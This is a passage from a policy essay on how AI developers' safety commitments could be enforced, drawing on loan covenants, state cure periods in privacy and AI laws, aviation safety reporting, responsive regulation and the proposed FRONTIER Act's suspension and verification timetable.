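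*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) covers a broader sample, all American public companies outside finance from 1996 to 2008. It identifies breaches from the companies' own reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Each year, between 10% and 20% of the companies reported being in breach. Afterwards these companies made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debts and paid less to shareholders. Their operating results and share prices improved, and the paper concludes that the lenders had raised the value of the average company in breach.

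Nini and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to force out their chief executives after violating a covenant. In the 2009 version of the study, the probability was steady at around 1.5% per quarter before a violation, then rose to more than 3% in the quarter of the violation and roughly 4% in the next. Poor performance explains part of this increase, but a clear effect remained after they controlled for it. Krispy Kreme, the doughnut company, replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as a concession to creditors after breaking a covenant, according to Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge*. Sufi observes in the same article that shareholders could have acted through the board earlier but did not seem to do so until the breach.

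This is encouraging evidence that a broken promise well short of disaster can lead to consequences for the person in charge. But the lenders were outsiders who could take away money the company needed. An internal committee at an AI developer would need comparable power, such as a right to block releases.

Lenders may treat similar breaches differently depending on their own finances. *Loan Covenants and the Bank Lending Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2017), a preliminary paper on the financial crisis, found that more than a third of the loans it studied breached a covenant in 2008 and 2009. Lenders in worse financial health were less likely to grant a waiver and more likely to force the borrower to reduce the loan. An enforcer with wide discretion over waivers may similarly be swayed by its own circumstances, and a company's own committee might be most inclined to forgive a breach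 when a delayed release would be most costly.

### Why fewer breaches can mean weaker promises

The share of American public companies reporting a covenant violation fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. It peaked at 18% during the 2001 recession and settled at around 5% from 2012. In *Losing Control?*, Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) investigated whether the share fell because borrowers had become safer or because lenders had stopped monitoring them.

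Covenants had become looser. The average set of loans in 2019 contained almost half as many financial covenants as in 1997, with more generous limits. To find out what lenders had lost, the researchers read the amendments that followed each new breach. They counted a breach as a true alarm if the lender imposed a significant change, such as a higher interest rate or a forced sale of assets, and as a false alarm if it simply granted a waiver. They counted a missed alarm when a company went bankrupt within a year without having broken a covenant.

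By this measure, more than half of the violations were false alarms. Among healthy companies, the share breaking a covenant in a year fell from over 5% in the late 1990s to under 0.5% by 2019, which accounted for 61% of the overall decline. A fall in the number of struggling companies accounted for another 25%. The remaining 14% arose because covenants caught only about half of struggling companies after the financial crisis, compared with more than 70% before it.

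Most of the decline was therefore harmless, and probably welcome to both sides, since each false alarm takes time and incurs legal fees. But missed alarms hurt lenders, who recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money when a company went bankrupt without an earlier violation. Griffin and colleagues might also overcount false alarms, because they would include a bare waiver that a lender carelessly granted to a troubled company.

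Anthropic finished evaluations three days late in 2024. If it was right that the risk was minimal, this breach resembles a false alarm of this kind. Lengthening the interval between evaluations made a repeat less likely, just as a looser covenant would. A developer that reports fewer breaches each year may have become more careful, or it may have reduced its commitments. Lenders can compare looser covenants with later bankruptcies to see what they are missing, but developers have no similar record of severe AI accidents to check against.

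### Cure rights in privacy and AI laws

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, a business violated the law only if it failed to cure an alleged problem within 30 days of receiving notice. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, which removed this right to cure from January 2023. The state's new privacy agency can still choose to give a business time to fix a problem, and may consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it had tried to fix the problem before the agency contacted it.

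Connecticut's privacy law made its mandatory cure period temporary from the start. From July 1, 2023 to December 31, 2024, the attorney general had to give a business 60 days to cure any violation that seemed curable. Since January 2025, the attorney general has been able to decide case by case whether to offer a chance to cure, based on factors such as the number of violations, the size of the business and the likelihood of injury to the public.

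Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, the attorney general must tell a company in writing which provisions it has allegedly violated, then wait 60 days before suing. To avoid the suit, the company must fix the violation and send a written statement that it has done so, with supporting documents, and that it has changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat. This is a demanding definition of a cure because the company must address the cause as well as the violation.

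The Texas cure right has no expiry date and no exception for deliberate violations, although most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent. One of them, according to the National Law Review, bans developing an AI system to intentionally encourage people to harm themselves. Even in that case, the attorney general would have to give notice and wait before suing under the act, though the company could face prosecution under other laws. Fines start at $10,000 for a curable violation and at $80,000 for one that a court finds uncurable.

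In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly enacted Senate Bill 26-189. Starting January 1, 2027, it applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education or health care. Developers must give the businesses that use these systems documentation on their intended uses and limitations. Those businesses must tell people that they use such a system and explain unfavorable decisions within 30 days. They must also let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review of the decision. The law usually doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

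Only the attorney general enforces these duties. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the company has 60 days from receiving notice to fix it, unless the attorney general can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that misses the deadline can be fined up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

| | Typical bank loan | Texas AI law | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
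|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice | The borrower reports its own breach to the lender | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Time to cure | A few days for interest, often about 30 for paperwork, usually none for financial covenants | 60 days after the attorney general gives notice | 60 days after the company receives notice |
| What counts as a cure | Doing what was missed, or obtaining a waiver | Fixing the violation, with documents and policy changes | The cure provision contains no definition |
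| What follows failure | The lender may demand repayment but usually renegotiates | The attorney general may sue | The attorney general may sue |
| Breaches with no right to cure | Usually those of financial covenants | None listed | Knowing or repeated violations, and those the attorney general considers incurable |
| When the right ends | With the loan | No expiry date | January 1, 2030 |

Neither state requires a company to stop using the disputed system during the 60 days. A Colorado employer that had failed to tell applicants about its screening software could keep using the software while it prepared the notices.

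### What enforcers have published about results

In July 2021, a year after enforcement of California's privacy law began, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the businesses that had received a notice had complied within the 30-day cure period. The other 25% were still within that period or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher. The following year, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had sold customers' data without telling them, ignored their requests to opt out, and failed to fix these problems within the cure period.

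Connecticut's attorney general reported in February 2024 that the office had issued more than a dozen cure notices in the law's first seven months. Far more businesses than that handle personal data in the state, so most had little direct experience of the cure process.

California's figure is good evidence that a notice from a state attorney general gets results quickly, but it does not count businesses that broke the law without receiving one. Suppose 2,000 businesses violate a law, the attorney general notifies 100 of them, and 75 fix the problem. The published cure rate would be 75%, but the process would have corrected less than 4% of violators.

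The notified businesses probably also differ from the rest. An investigator can spot a missing privacy notice on a company's website, and the company can add one in an afternoon. Secretly sharing data with a partner is harder to detect and more expensive to stop. A high cure rate may therefore partly reflect how easy the detected violations were to fix. Some businesses may also have put off complying because they knew they would get 30 days' warning, and they would still count as successes if they complied after the notice.

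Breaches of loan agreements are easier to study, because borrowers have to disclose them whether or not the lender has noticed. A safety framework could adopt this rule by requiring staff to report every missed commitment to the board, including those the company fixed within days.

Colorado will publish more than California did. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many lawsuits the office filed and completed, how many cure periods it offered, how many companies failed to meet them, and in how many cases no cure was possible. The law guarantees only two of these reports, because the subsection that requires them expires on January 1, 2030. Readers will be able to calculate a cure rate from the reports, but not how many violations the attorney general never found. There may be many undetected violations, because the legislature budgeted only $46,190 for the first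 year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Colorado's dispute over the time limit

Senate Bill 26-189 replaced a stricter 2024 law that would have required companies to assess their systems' impact and prevent discriminatory results. xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the 2024 law in court before it took effect. The replacement dropped those duties and kept mainly notice and disclosure requirements (Mondaq, 2026). A working group appointed by the governor drafted most of the replacement.

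Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, accepted nearly all of the group's text but insisted that the right to cure expire after three years. The draft would have given companies up to 90 days to cure a violation, according to the Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. Rodriguez compared this extended right to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and his bill cut the period to 60 days and added the expiry date.

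Adam Burrows of the venture capital firm Range Ventures objected to the cure period's expiry but supported the rest of the bill. Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his argument that a start-up founded two years later might not know which disclosures applied to it, and should have the same chance to correct a mistake as existing companies. At a Senate committee hearing on May 5, other witnesses criticised the cure period from the opposite side. According to Reed Smith (2026), they also wanted individuals to be able to sue, because the attorney general's office had limited resources. The bill's supporters warned that significant amendments would undo a compromise that took six months to reach.

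The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) already contained the 60-day cure period and the 2030 expiry when Rodriguez introduced it, and neither changed before passage. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on May 14.

The two sides disagreed about what a cure right is for. If it is meant to help everyone adjust to a new law, it should end once the attorney general has issued rules and businesses have had time to learn them. If it is meant to forgive newcomers' honest mistakes, there is no obvious reason for it to end in 2030, because new companies will still be starting up. Burrows is right that those companies will lose something, but they will have several years of rules and examples to learn from, which the first companies under the law do not have, and most laws guarantee newcomers no grace period.

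The expiry means that from 2030 the attorney general will no longer have to offer a cure period before suing, but can still choose to send a warning. A start-up would then depend on the attorney general's restraint, as businesses in Connecticut have since 2025. Legislators could have met more of Burrows's objection by keeping a cure right for a company's first violation in its first two years, but they would then have needed a rule to stop established companies from claiming it through new subsidiaries.

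Rodriguez's comparison fits the enacted version less well than the draft, because a company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the law can lose its cure period. But this exception depends on proof, and the attorney general, with less than half a staff position budgeted for the work, may struggle to show what a company knew. The office may find it easier to send the notice and wait 60 days.

### How safety breaches differ

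Some breaches of a safety framework closely resemble the ones these laws cover. A late Risk Report, an unpublished policy change and a missed update to the board are all failures to disclose, which the company can cure by supplying the document. A late document may still have lost some of its value. If Anthropic released a new model while a Risk Report was overdue, readers could study the report afterwards but could no longer use it to argue against the release.

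Missed testing is harder to remedy. A developer that releases a model without a promised evaluation can run it during a cure period. The breach did no damage if the model proves safe, but if the model can help someone build a biological weapon, people may already have used it for that, and withdrawing it would protect only against future misuse. Theft of model weights is even harder to remedy, because the developer can improve its security but cannot retrieve the copies.

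Lenders can grant waivers readily because they are mostly risking their own money and can charge for the extra risk. An AI developer that excuses its own breach may be exposing other people to a risk they have no say in and get nothing for. Privacy laws are a closer comparison, because an attorney general gives businesses time to fix violations that affect other people. Customers whose data a company has sold cannot get it back either, although the possible harm is usually much smaller than from an AI developer's breach.

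It is also easier to tell whether a borrower has cured a breach, because the lender can recalculate the current ratio next quarter and compare it with the limit. Anthropic abandoned most of its capability thresholds partly because it could not tell whether its models had passed them, so an enforcer might not know at the end of a cure period whether the company had cured its breach.

Anthropic ran exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Whether or not this broke a commitment, it shows the limits of a cure. Turning the filters on would protect later exchanges, but it could not take back anything dangerous that a contractor had already learned.

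## How a cure period changes a developer's incentives

Under a cure period like those in Texas and Colorado, a developer that skipped a safety test could keep selling the untested model while it fixed the violation. Whether skipping the test pays then depends on how much the developer earns by releasing early, how likely it is to be caught, and what it loses if caught.

### A skipped test in invented numbers

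Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for 20 days before release. It skips the test, releases the model 20 days early, and makes an extra $5 million on each of those days. Its gain, G, is $100 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Let p be the probability that somebody detects the breach and gives notice, and let F be the fine. Assume the company cares only about its average financial result, the model would pass the test, and running the test costs the same before or after release.

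Without a cure right, a developer that skips a test must pay the fine, F, whenever it is caught. If the chance of being caught is p and skipping the test gains the developer G, its expected net gain is G − pF. The fine therefore deters the developer only if pF is at least G. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, which is far too little if G is $100 million. Even if detection were certain, the developer would keep $99 million. If the chance of detection were 20%, the fine would have to be $500 million to deter it.

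A cure right without suspension makes the breach slightly more profitable. Although the developer promised to test before release, in effect it has to test only if somebody complains. When notice arrives, it runs the test with the model still on sale, finishes within the cure period and pays nothing. It keeps the whole $100 million whether or not anyone catches the breach, and a larger fine would make no difference because the developer would never pay it.

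Now suppose the rule requires suspension during cure, so the developer has to withdraw the model until it completes the test. It loses 20 days of sales, which cancels out the 20 days it gained. It also pays s, the cost of withdrawing and restarting the service, including refunds and the customers who leave for good. A developer that escapes detection still gains G, but one that gets caught ends up worse off by s than if it had kept its promise. The average result is:

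(1 − p) × G − p × s = G − p(G + s)

The breach is no longer profitable once the chance of detection, p, reaches G/(G + s). If G is $100 million and s is $50 million, the rule deters the developer only if p is at least 100/150, or two in three.

| Chance of detection | $1 million fine, no cure right | Cure right, no suspension | Suspension during cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $99.8 million gain | $100 million gain | $70 million gain |
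| 70% | $99.3 million gain | $100 million gain | $5 million loss |
| 100% | $99 million gain | $100 million gain | $50 million loss |

Deterrence depends heavily on the cost of restarting. If s were zero, a developer that got caught would be no worse off than one that had kept its promise, so it might as well take the chance. Suspension costs more if the model is earning more when notice arrives. At $10 million a day, 20 days offline would cost $200 million, and a 40% chance of detection would be enough to deter the breach.

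A developer that expects its model to fail has more to gain by skipping the test, because an honest result would delay the release by more than 20 days. The rule should therefore keep the model offline until it passes or has adequate safeguards, not just until someone runs the test. A developer could also run the test quietly after release and finish before anyone gave notice, so there would be nothing to cure and no reason for a suspension. The rule could prevent this by setting a minimum suspension equal to the number of days the developer saved by releasing before testing.

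### What suspension would look like

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow a form of suspension during cure in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to cure before issuing a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. If the danger was too imminent for that, the secretary could issue the order at once, and the developer would get its chance to cure during the suspension. The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

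A skipped test would not by itself justify such an order. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that wanted suspension to follow ordinary breaches would have to write that into its own framework, but it could borrow details from the bill, which requires each order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the risk.

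The main objection to suspension is that it also hurts customers, some of whom may depend on the model for important work. An enforcer could reduce this harm by suspending the model only for particular users or purposes, which the bill allows. But a partial suspension is a weaker deterrent. If it halved both the lost sales and the restarting cost in the example, a developer that got caught would lose $75 million after gaining $100 million, so the breach would be profitable even if detection were certain. A partial suspension may be enough to protect the public when only one use of the model is dangerous, but the developer would also need to face another penalty.

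A mistaken finding that suspended the model in the example would also cost an innocent developer $150 million. Under the bill, a developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. Thirty days is quick for a government hearing, but a developer accused of skipping a 20-day test could run the test in less time. An appeal to an internal committee would be useful only if the committee decided within days.

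### The case for leniency

In the example, suspension works only if p is at least 0.67, and p depends largely on whether employees report missed tests. The people who know that a test was not run are mostly those who should have run it and their colleagues. They may keep quiet if a report is likely to get somebody dismissed, but they have much less reason to if the company usually responds by running the test and nobody loses their job.

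Suppose leniency towards the people involved raises p from 0.2 to 0.7. Under suspension during cure, the developer's average result from the breach then changes from a gain of $70 million to a loss of $5 million. A $400 million fine with a 20% chance of detection costs the developer $80 million on average, so the breach would still be profitable. A milder consequence can therefore deter more than a harsher one if it makes people much more willing to report.

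Without suspension, the company gains $100 million from the breach at either value of p. More reports would still lead to more repairs, since the company would run the missing test in 70% of cases instead of 20%, but it would have no financial reason to run the test before release. The argument for leniency therefore applies mainly to employees who report or make mistakes, because a company given the same leniency loses nothing when detection becomes more likely.

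### What aviation learned about reporting

Aviation has the longest record of waiving punishment in exchange for information. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA recounts in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

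The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Most pilots' and controllers' organisations opposed it because they distrusted the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no such power, took over handling the reports in April 1976. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the number of reports then rose about tenfold and soon exceeded 5,000 a year, though the system's designers had expected 2,000.

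NASA removes the names from each report, and the FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may record a finding, but under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not fine the person or suspend their licence on four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years, and must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have become aware of it.

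Much of the tenfold increase in reports probably came from sending them to an organisation that pilots trusted, rather than from immunity, because the FAA had already decided to waive discipline in 1975, when it ran the programme itself. An AI company that promised leniency but sent every report to the manager who approved the release might likewise receive few reports.

Supporters of immunity also pointed to an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions. Eisenbraun relays their testimony that the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year and reports then fell dramatically. The dates are wrong, because the FAA extended the immunity to the end of 1971 in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). The FAA's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), gives a different reason for ending it, which is that later data had only confirmed the first year's findings.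 Reports may still have fallen, but the testimony came from people who wanted to keep their members' immunity.

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but that the immunity rule had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, replied that the FAA had lost about 28% of the blocked cases because it had missed the 45-day deadline for checking with NASA.

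Bond wanted to abolish the immunity but settled for narrowing it in 1979. One report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but the change limited protection to the person who filed it, and only if they had no previous violation. Eisenbraun worried that reports would dwindle or change in character. But the system grew, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Growth in air travel must account for part of the increase, but a reporting scheme can evidently deny immunity to repeat offenders and still attract many reports.

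None of these figures measures p, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Some evidence comes from a related scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which airlines and the FAA respond to employees' reports with corrective action instead of punishment. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) counted 760 reports from its members in the first half of the year, of which 703 were sole-source, meaning that the FAA had no other way of learning about the event. The FAA would probably have missed most of the events if employees had kept quiet, though some of them might have reported without a promise of leniency.

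### When the company gets the leniency

Pilots mostly report their own mistakes, whereas a company may decide to skip a safety test. The FAA also offers leniency to companies, and a case at Southwest Airlines shows what can go wrong. In March 2007 the airline discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections of 46 Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks. The FAA had ordered such inspections after an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988.

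Southwest told its FAA inspector the next day. FAA rules required the airline to ground the planes until it had checked them. But the inspector let them keep flying and encouraged Southwest to make a formal voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. The planes made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

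Feith concluded in *Former NTSB Investigator in Charge Offers Safety of Flight Assessment*, written on Southwest's behalf, that the flights had posed no risk to the public. He may have been right, but the airline could not have known which planes had cracks until it inspected them. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the FAA later proposed a fine of more than $10 million and called the flights after the disclosure the most egregious part of the violation.

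The rules required suspension, but Southwest in effect had a cure period without it. A single inspector could waive the suspension, and was also responsible for accepting the disclosure and closing the case. Southwest had disclosed similar violations before. It broke four safety directives eight times between December 2006 and early 2008, and the FAA kept accepting its proposed solutions without making sure they worked. The inspector general called this a pattern of "excessive leniency".

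The FAA was less lenient with one of its own staff who had raised the alarm. It took him off oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint against him that was never substantiated, but only transferred the inspector who had let the planes fly. Such treatment would discourage others from reporting, and so reduce p.

A developer could avoid several of these failures by making suspension automatic, so that lifting it early required a second person's approval. But automatic suspension would give the developer a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose the developer in the invented example accidentally skipped the test and found out after release. It would lose s, or $50 million, if it reported itself, but only $5 million on average if it stayed silent and p is 0.7.

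An extra penalty for concealment would make honesty the cheaper option if it were at least $64 million when p is 0.7, or $600 million when p is 0.2. Protecting employees who report therefore makes it easier to get companies to report themselves, because a company has less to gain from silence if it expects its staff to speak up.

### Which breaches deserve a chance to cure

A cure period works best when the cure restores what the commitment was meant to protect.

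| Breach | What a cure can restore | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Late Risk Report | Nearly everything, if no release depended on it | A cure period, with new releases on hold until publication |
| Skipped safety test | Protection from the day of withdrawal, but not for earlier use | A cure period with the model suspended |
| Released or stolen model weights | Almost nothing, because nobody can recall the copies | No cure period; immediate notice and containment |

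A developer that had to hold back new releases until it published a late Risk Report would lose little if it published quickly. But when weights are stolen, the developer's breach is usually the poor security that allowed the theft. The developer can add a missing access control, but somebody may already have used the gap to copy the model. Breaches of security commitments should therefore have a much shorter cure period than paperwork breaches, perhaps a few days, and the developer should restrict access to the weights until it has closed the gap.

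A developer should lose the right to cure a breach it committed deliberately. Leniency is meant to bring mistakes to light, and a company that deliberately skips a test already knows what it has done. Letting it cure the breach without penalty would reward the decision to skip the test. Intent is difficult to prove, but a developer could make it easier by requiring whoever approves a release to sign a list of completed tests. If the approver signed a list with a required test missing, the company would have to treat the breach as deliberate unless the approver could show otherwise.

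Repeated breaches call for a similar exclusion. A developer that could cure every time might skip the test for every model, as Southwest kept disclosing violations. The FAA's five-year limit for individual pilots is a reasonable starting point, although a company that makes many commitments will break some by accident. The exclusion could apply when the company breaks the same commitment again, or when a new breach has a cause it had promised to fix. The inspector general similarly recommended that inspectors check whether the airline had properly fixed a problem before accepting another disclosure about it.

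Irreversible breaches should have no cure period, but people still need a reason to report them quickly. If employees expected to be dismissed after a theft, they might spend the first hours hiding their mistakes instead of warning others. An employee who promptly reports an honest mistake should keep their protection from dismissal even when the company loses its right to cure. The company could be required to report the breach, with a separate penalty for failing to do so.

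### Who pays and who decides

The calculation treats the developer as one decision-maker, but the person who approves an early release may bear little of its cost. Suppose an executive earns a $2 million bonus for meeting a launch date. If the company has to withdraw the model, shareholders bear most of the $150 million loss and the executive keeps the bonus. The executive could therefore profit from skipping the test even if detection were certain. An executive might also care more about beating a competitor than about money, and a suspension months later would not undo that.

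Taking back the bonus reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it, because with a 70% chance of detection the executive would still keep $600,000 on average. To remove it, the company would have to make the executive lose about $2.9 million when caught, by recovering the bonus and cancelling roughly another $900,000 in shares or future pay. It could also suspend the executive's authority to approve releases, which might matter more to somebody who is already rich. The FAA can similarly suspend the licences pilots need for their work, but AI executives need no licence to approve a model.

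Executives sometimes face personal consequences when their companies break promises, as some chief executives did when their companies broke loan covenants. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. These penalties would give executives a strong personal reason to obey a suspension, but would not apply to the skipped test that came before it.

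Harsh personal penalties could also reduce p, since an executive who fears prison has more reason to hide a breach and to pressure others to keep quiet. As a compromise modeled on the aviation rules, a developer could protect people who make honest mistakes and report them promptly, and reserve personal penalties for those who knowingly approve a breach, conceal one or retaliate against the person who reported it. Executives could then protect themselves by admitting a mistake early, while those who gambled on not getting caught would risk personal penalties.

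## Escalation steps and deadlines

If a company has not fixed a breach by the end of the cure period, the case has to go to someone with more power to act. Regulators often arrange this as a series of steps that start mild and become harsher. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how such a series should work.

### Why regulators start with persuasion

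Ayres and Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At its base, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom. When a company starts to comply, the regulator goes back to persuasion.

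Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies that break a rule will fix the problem once somebody points it out. Punishing those companies immediately could make them resentful and less open. Other companies comply only under pressure. The regulator usually can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, but it can learn from how a company responds to the first request.

A company has little reason to comply with a first, polite request to fix a breach unless refusing could eventually lead to a sanction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fix would cost the company $40 million and the final sanction would cost it $100 million. A company that cares only about money will agree to the first request if it thinks the chance of eventually being sanctioned is above 40%. If it thinks the chance is lower, it can ignore that request and every warning that follows.

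A sanction can also be too severe to be credible. A regulator whose only power is to close a large company will hesitate to use it, because customers and employees would suffer too, and the company knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have a range of sanctions, so that the next step is always one they might plausibly take. A company's own committee would have the same problem if it could only dismiss the chief executive. Its threats would be more credible if it could also delay a single release.

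Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator dealing with potentially catastrophic risks may have to begin near the top of the enforcement pyramid. If a developer is about to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a month of letters is too slow. Baldwin and Black also argued that competition often influences companies more than anything the regulator does.

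Braithwaite's *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002) argues that regulators should presume that persuasion comes first, even on serious matters such as nuclear safety, but can override that presumption for compelling reasons. This answers the objection about urgent cases well, as long as somebody recognises them early and can move quickly to the top escalation step. The objection about competition is harder to answer. If a developer thinks a few weeks' lead is worth billions, only a step that takes the lead away, such as suspending the model, is likely to change its decision.

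### Automatic and discretionary steps

An escalation step is automatic if the case moves up on a set date or after a set event, whether or not anyone wants it to. It is discretionary if someone has to choose to move the case up.

A threat weakens quickly when it depends on several discretionary steps in a row. Suppose three people in turn must each decide to escalate a case before the $100 million sanction applies, and each does so 70% of the time. The sanction then follows in only about 34% of cases, so refusing to cooperate costs a company $34 million on average, which is less than the $40 million fix. If the first two steps were automatic, refusing would cost $70 million on average, and the company would do better to comply at the start.

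Anyone responsible for a discretionary step can block it by doing nothing. They may be busy, friendly with the person accused, or unsure whether the case is serious enough, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

An automatic step is harder to block when the deadline arrives, so a company that wants to avoid it has to act earlier or later. It can delay the finding that starts the deadline period, submit an empty answer that technically meets the deadline, obtain an extension or amend the rule. The step guarantees only that someone receives the case, and that person may ignore it.

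Automatic escalation also sends trivial cases to directors. More than half of the loan covenant violations that Griffin and colleagues examined were false alarms, and directors who receive dozens of false alarms may stop reading the reports closely. It therefore makes sense to deliver information automatically but leave more discretion over the harshest penalties.

Several bills in Congress divide the steps roughly this way. One would require large AI data centres to report their environmental effects every year. If an operator didn't report, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask it to correct this, and could fine it if the report was still missing six months after the due date, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill doesn't set the amount of the fine, so operators can't tell how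 much ignoring the request would cost.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a much more severe final step. Companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

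### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models, specifies the steps in much more detail. Its escalation timetable applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk.

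The verifier must report at least every six months. It sends each report at the same time to the company and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the company cannot keep an adverse assessment from the government while preparing a reply.

The company then has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. Within seven days of receiving this answer, the verifier must give the company a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30, the company must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the verifier's main findings and this opinion. It must also publish a summary of the original assessment and a redacted copy by then.

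These steps begin automatically. A company that misses one of its own deadlines could be fined up to $1 million for each day it is late, but only if the U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, chooses to sue.

The Under Secretary might not see the verifier's opinion until nine days after the company does. The bill also does not require the post-assessment report to include the company's written answer, so the government could receive the opinion without the plan it discusses. The Under Secretary may, but need not, ask for supporting materials, require more by regulation, or order a further assessment to check whether the company has made the corrections.

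A separate annual audit would cover a larger group of developers and check whether each had substantially complied with its framework. Each developer would have to publish the results within 30 days, but the bill sets no deadline for responding to the auditor's recommendations. If only the auditor noticed a skipped test, the public would learn of it, but the 14-day period would not start.

None of this is law, and the sponsors are rewriting the bill. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The text was still unavailable on November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the update would preserve stricter state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new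 duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits.

These deadlines come from the July text, and the sponsors may change them. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier model safety, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

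The timetable would take a while to start even after passage. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year to hire a verifier once the department had licensed one with room for clients. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, warned that a market of verifiers would take years to set up.

### Faster routes for new information and urgent danger

The bill gives a verifier seven days to send a supplemental report once it determines, between assessments, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the corrections it recommended are no longer enough, or that something in the company's post-assessment report is inaccurate or misleading. The company then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has another seven to give its opinion. The company must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving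 the supplemental report.

This track could catch broken promises to fix a problem. If a company told the Under Secretary it would run a missing test by April 30 and then did not, its statement would no longer be accurate, and the verifier would have to report this. But the bill requires companies to publish only the regular assessments, so the public might not learn about the supplemental ones.

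If the verifier determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Braithwaite's reply to his critics requires a fast route of this kind. But the 72 hours start only when the verifier makes its determination, so it could spend three weeks debating whether a danger was imminent and still meet the deadline.

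The licensing rules give verifiers a reason not to ignore failures. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the company did not make.

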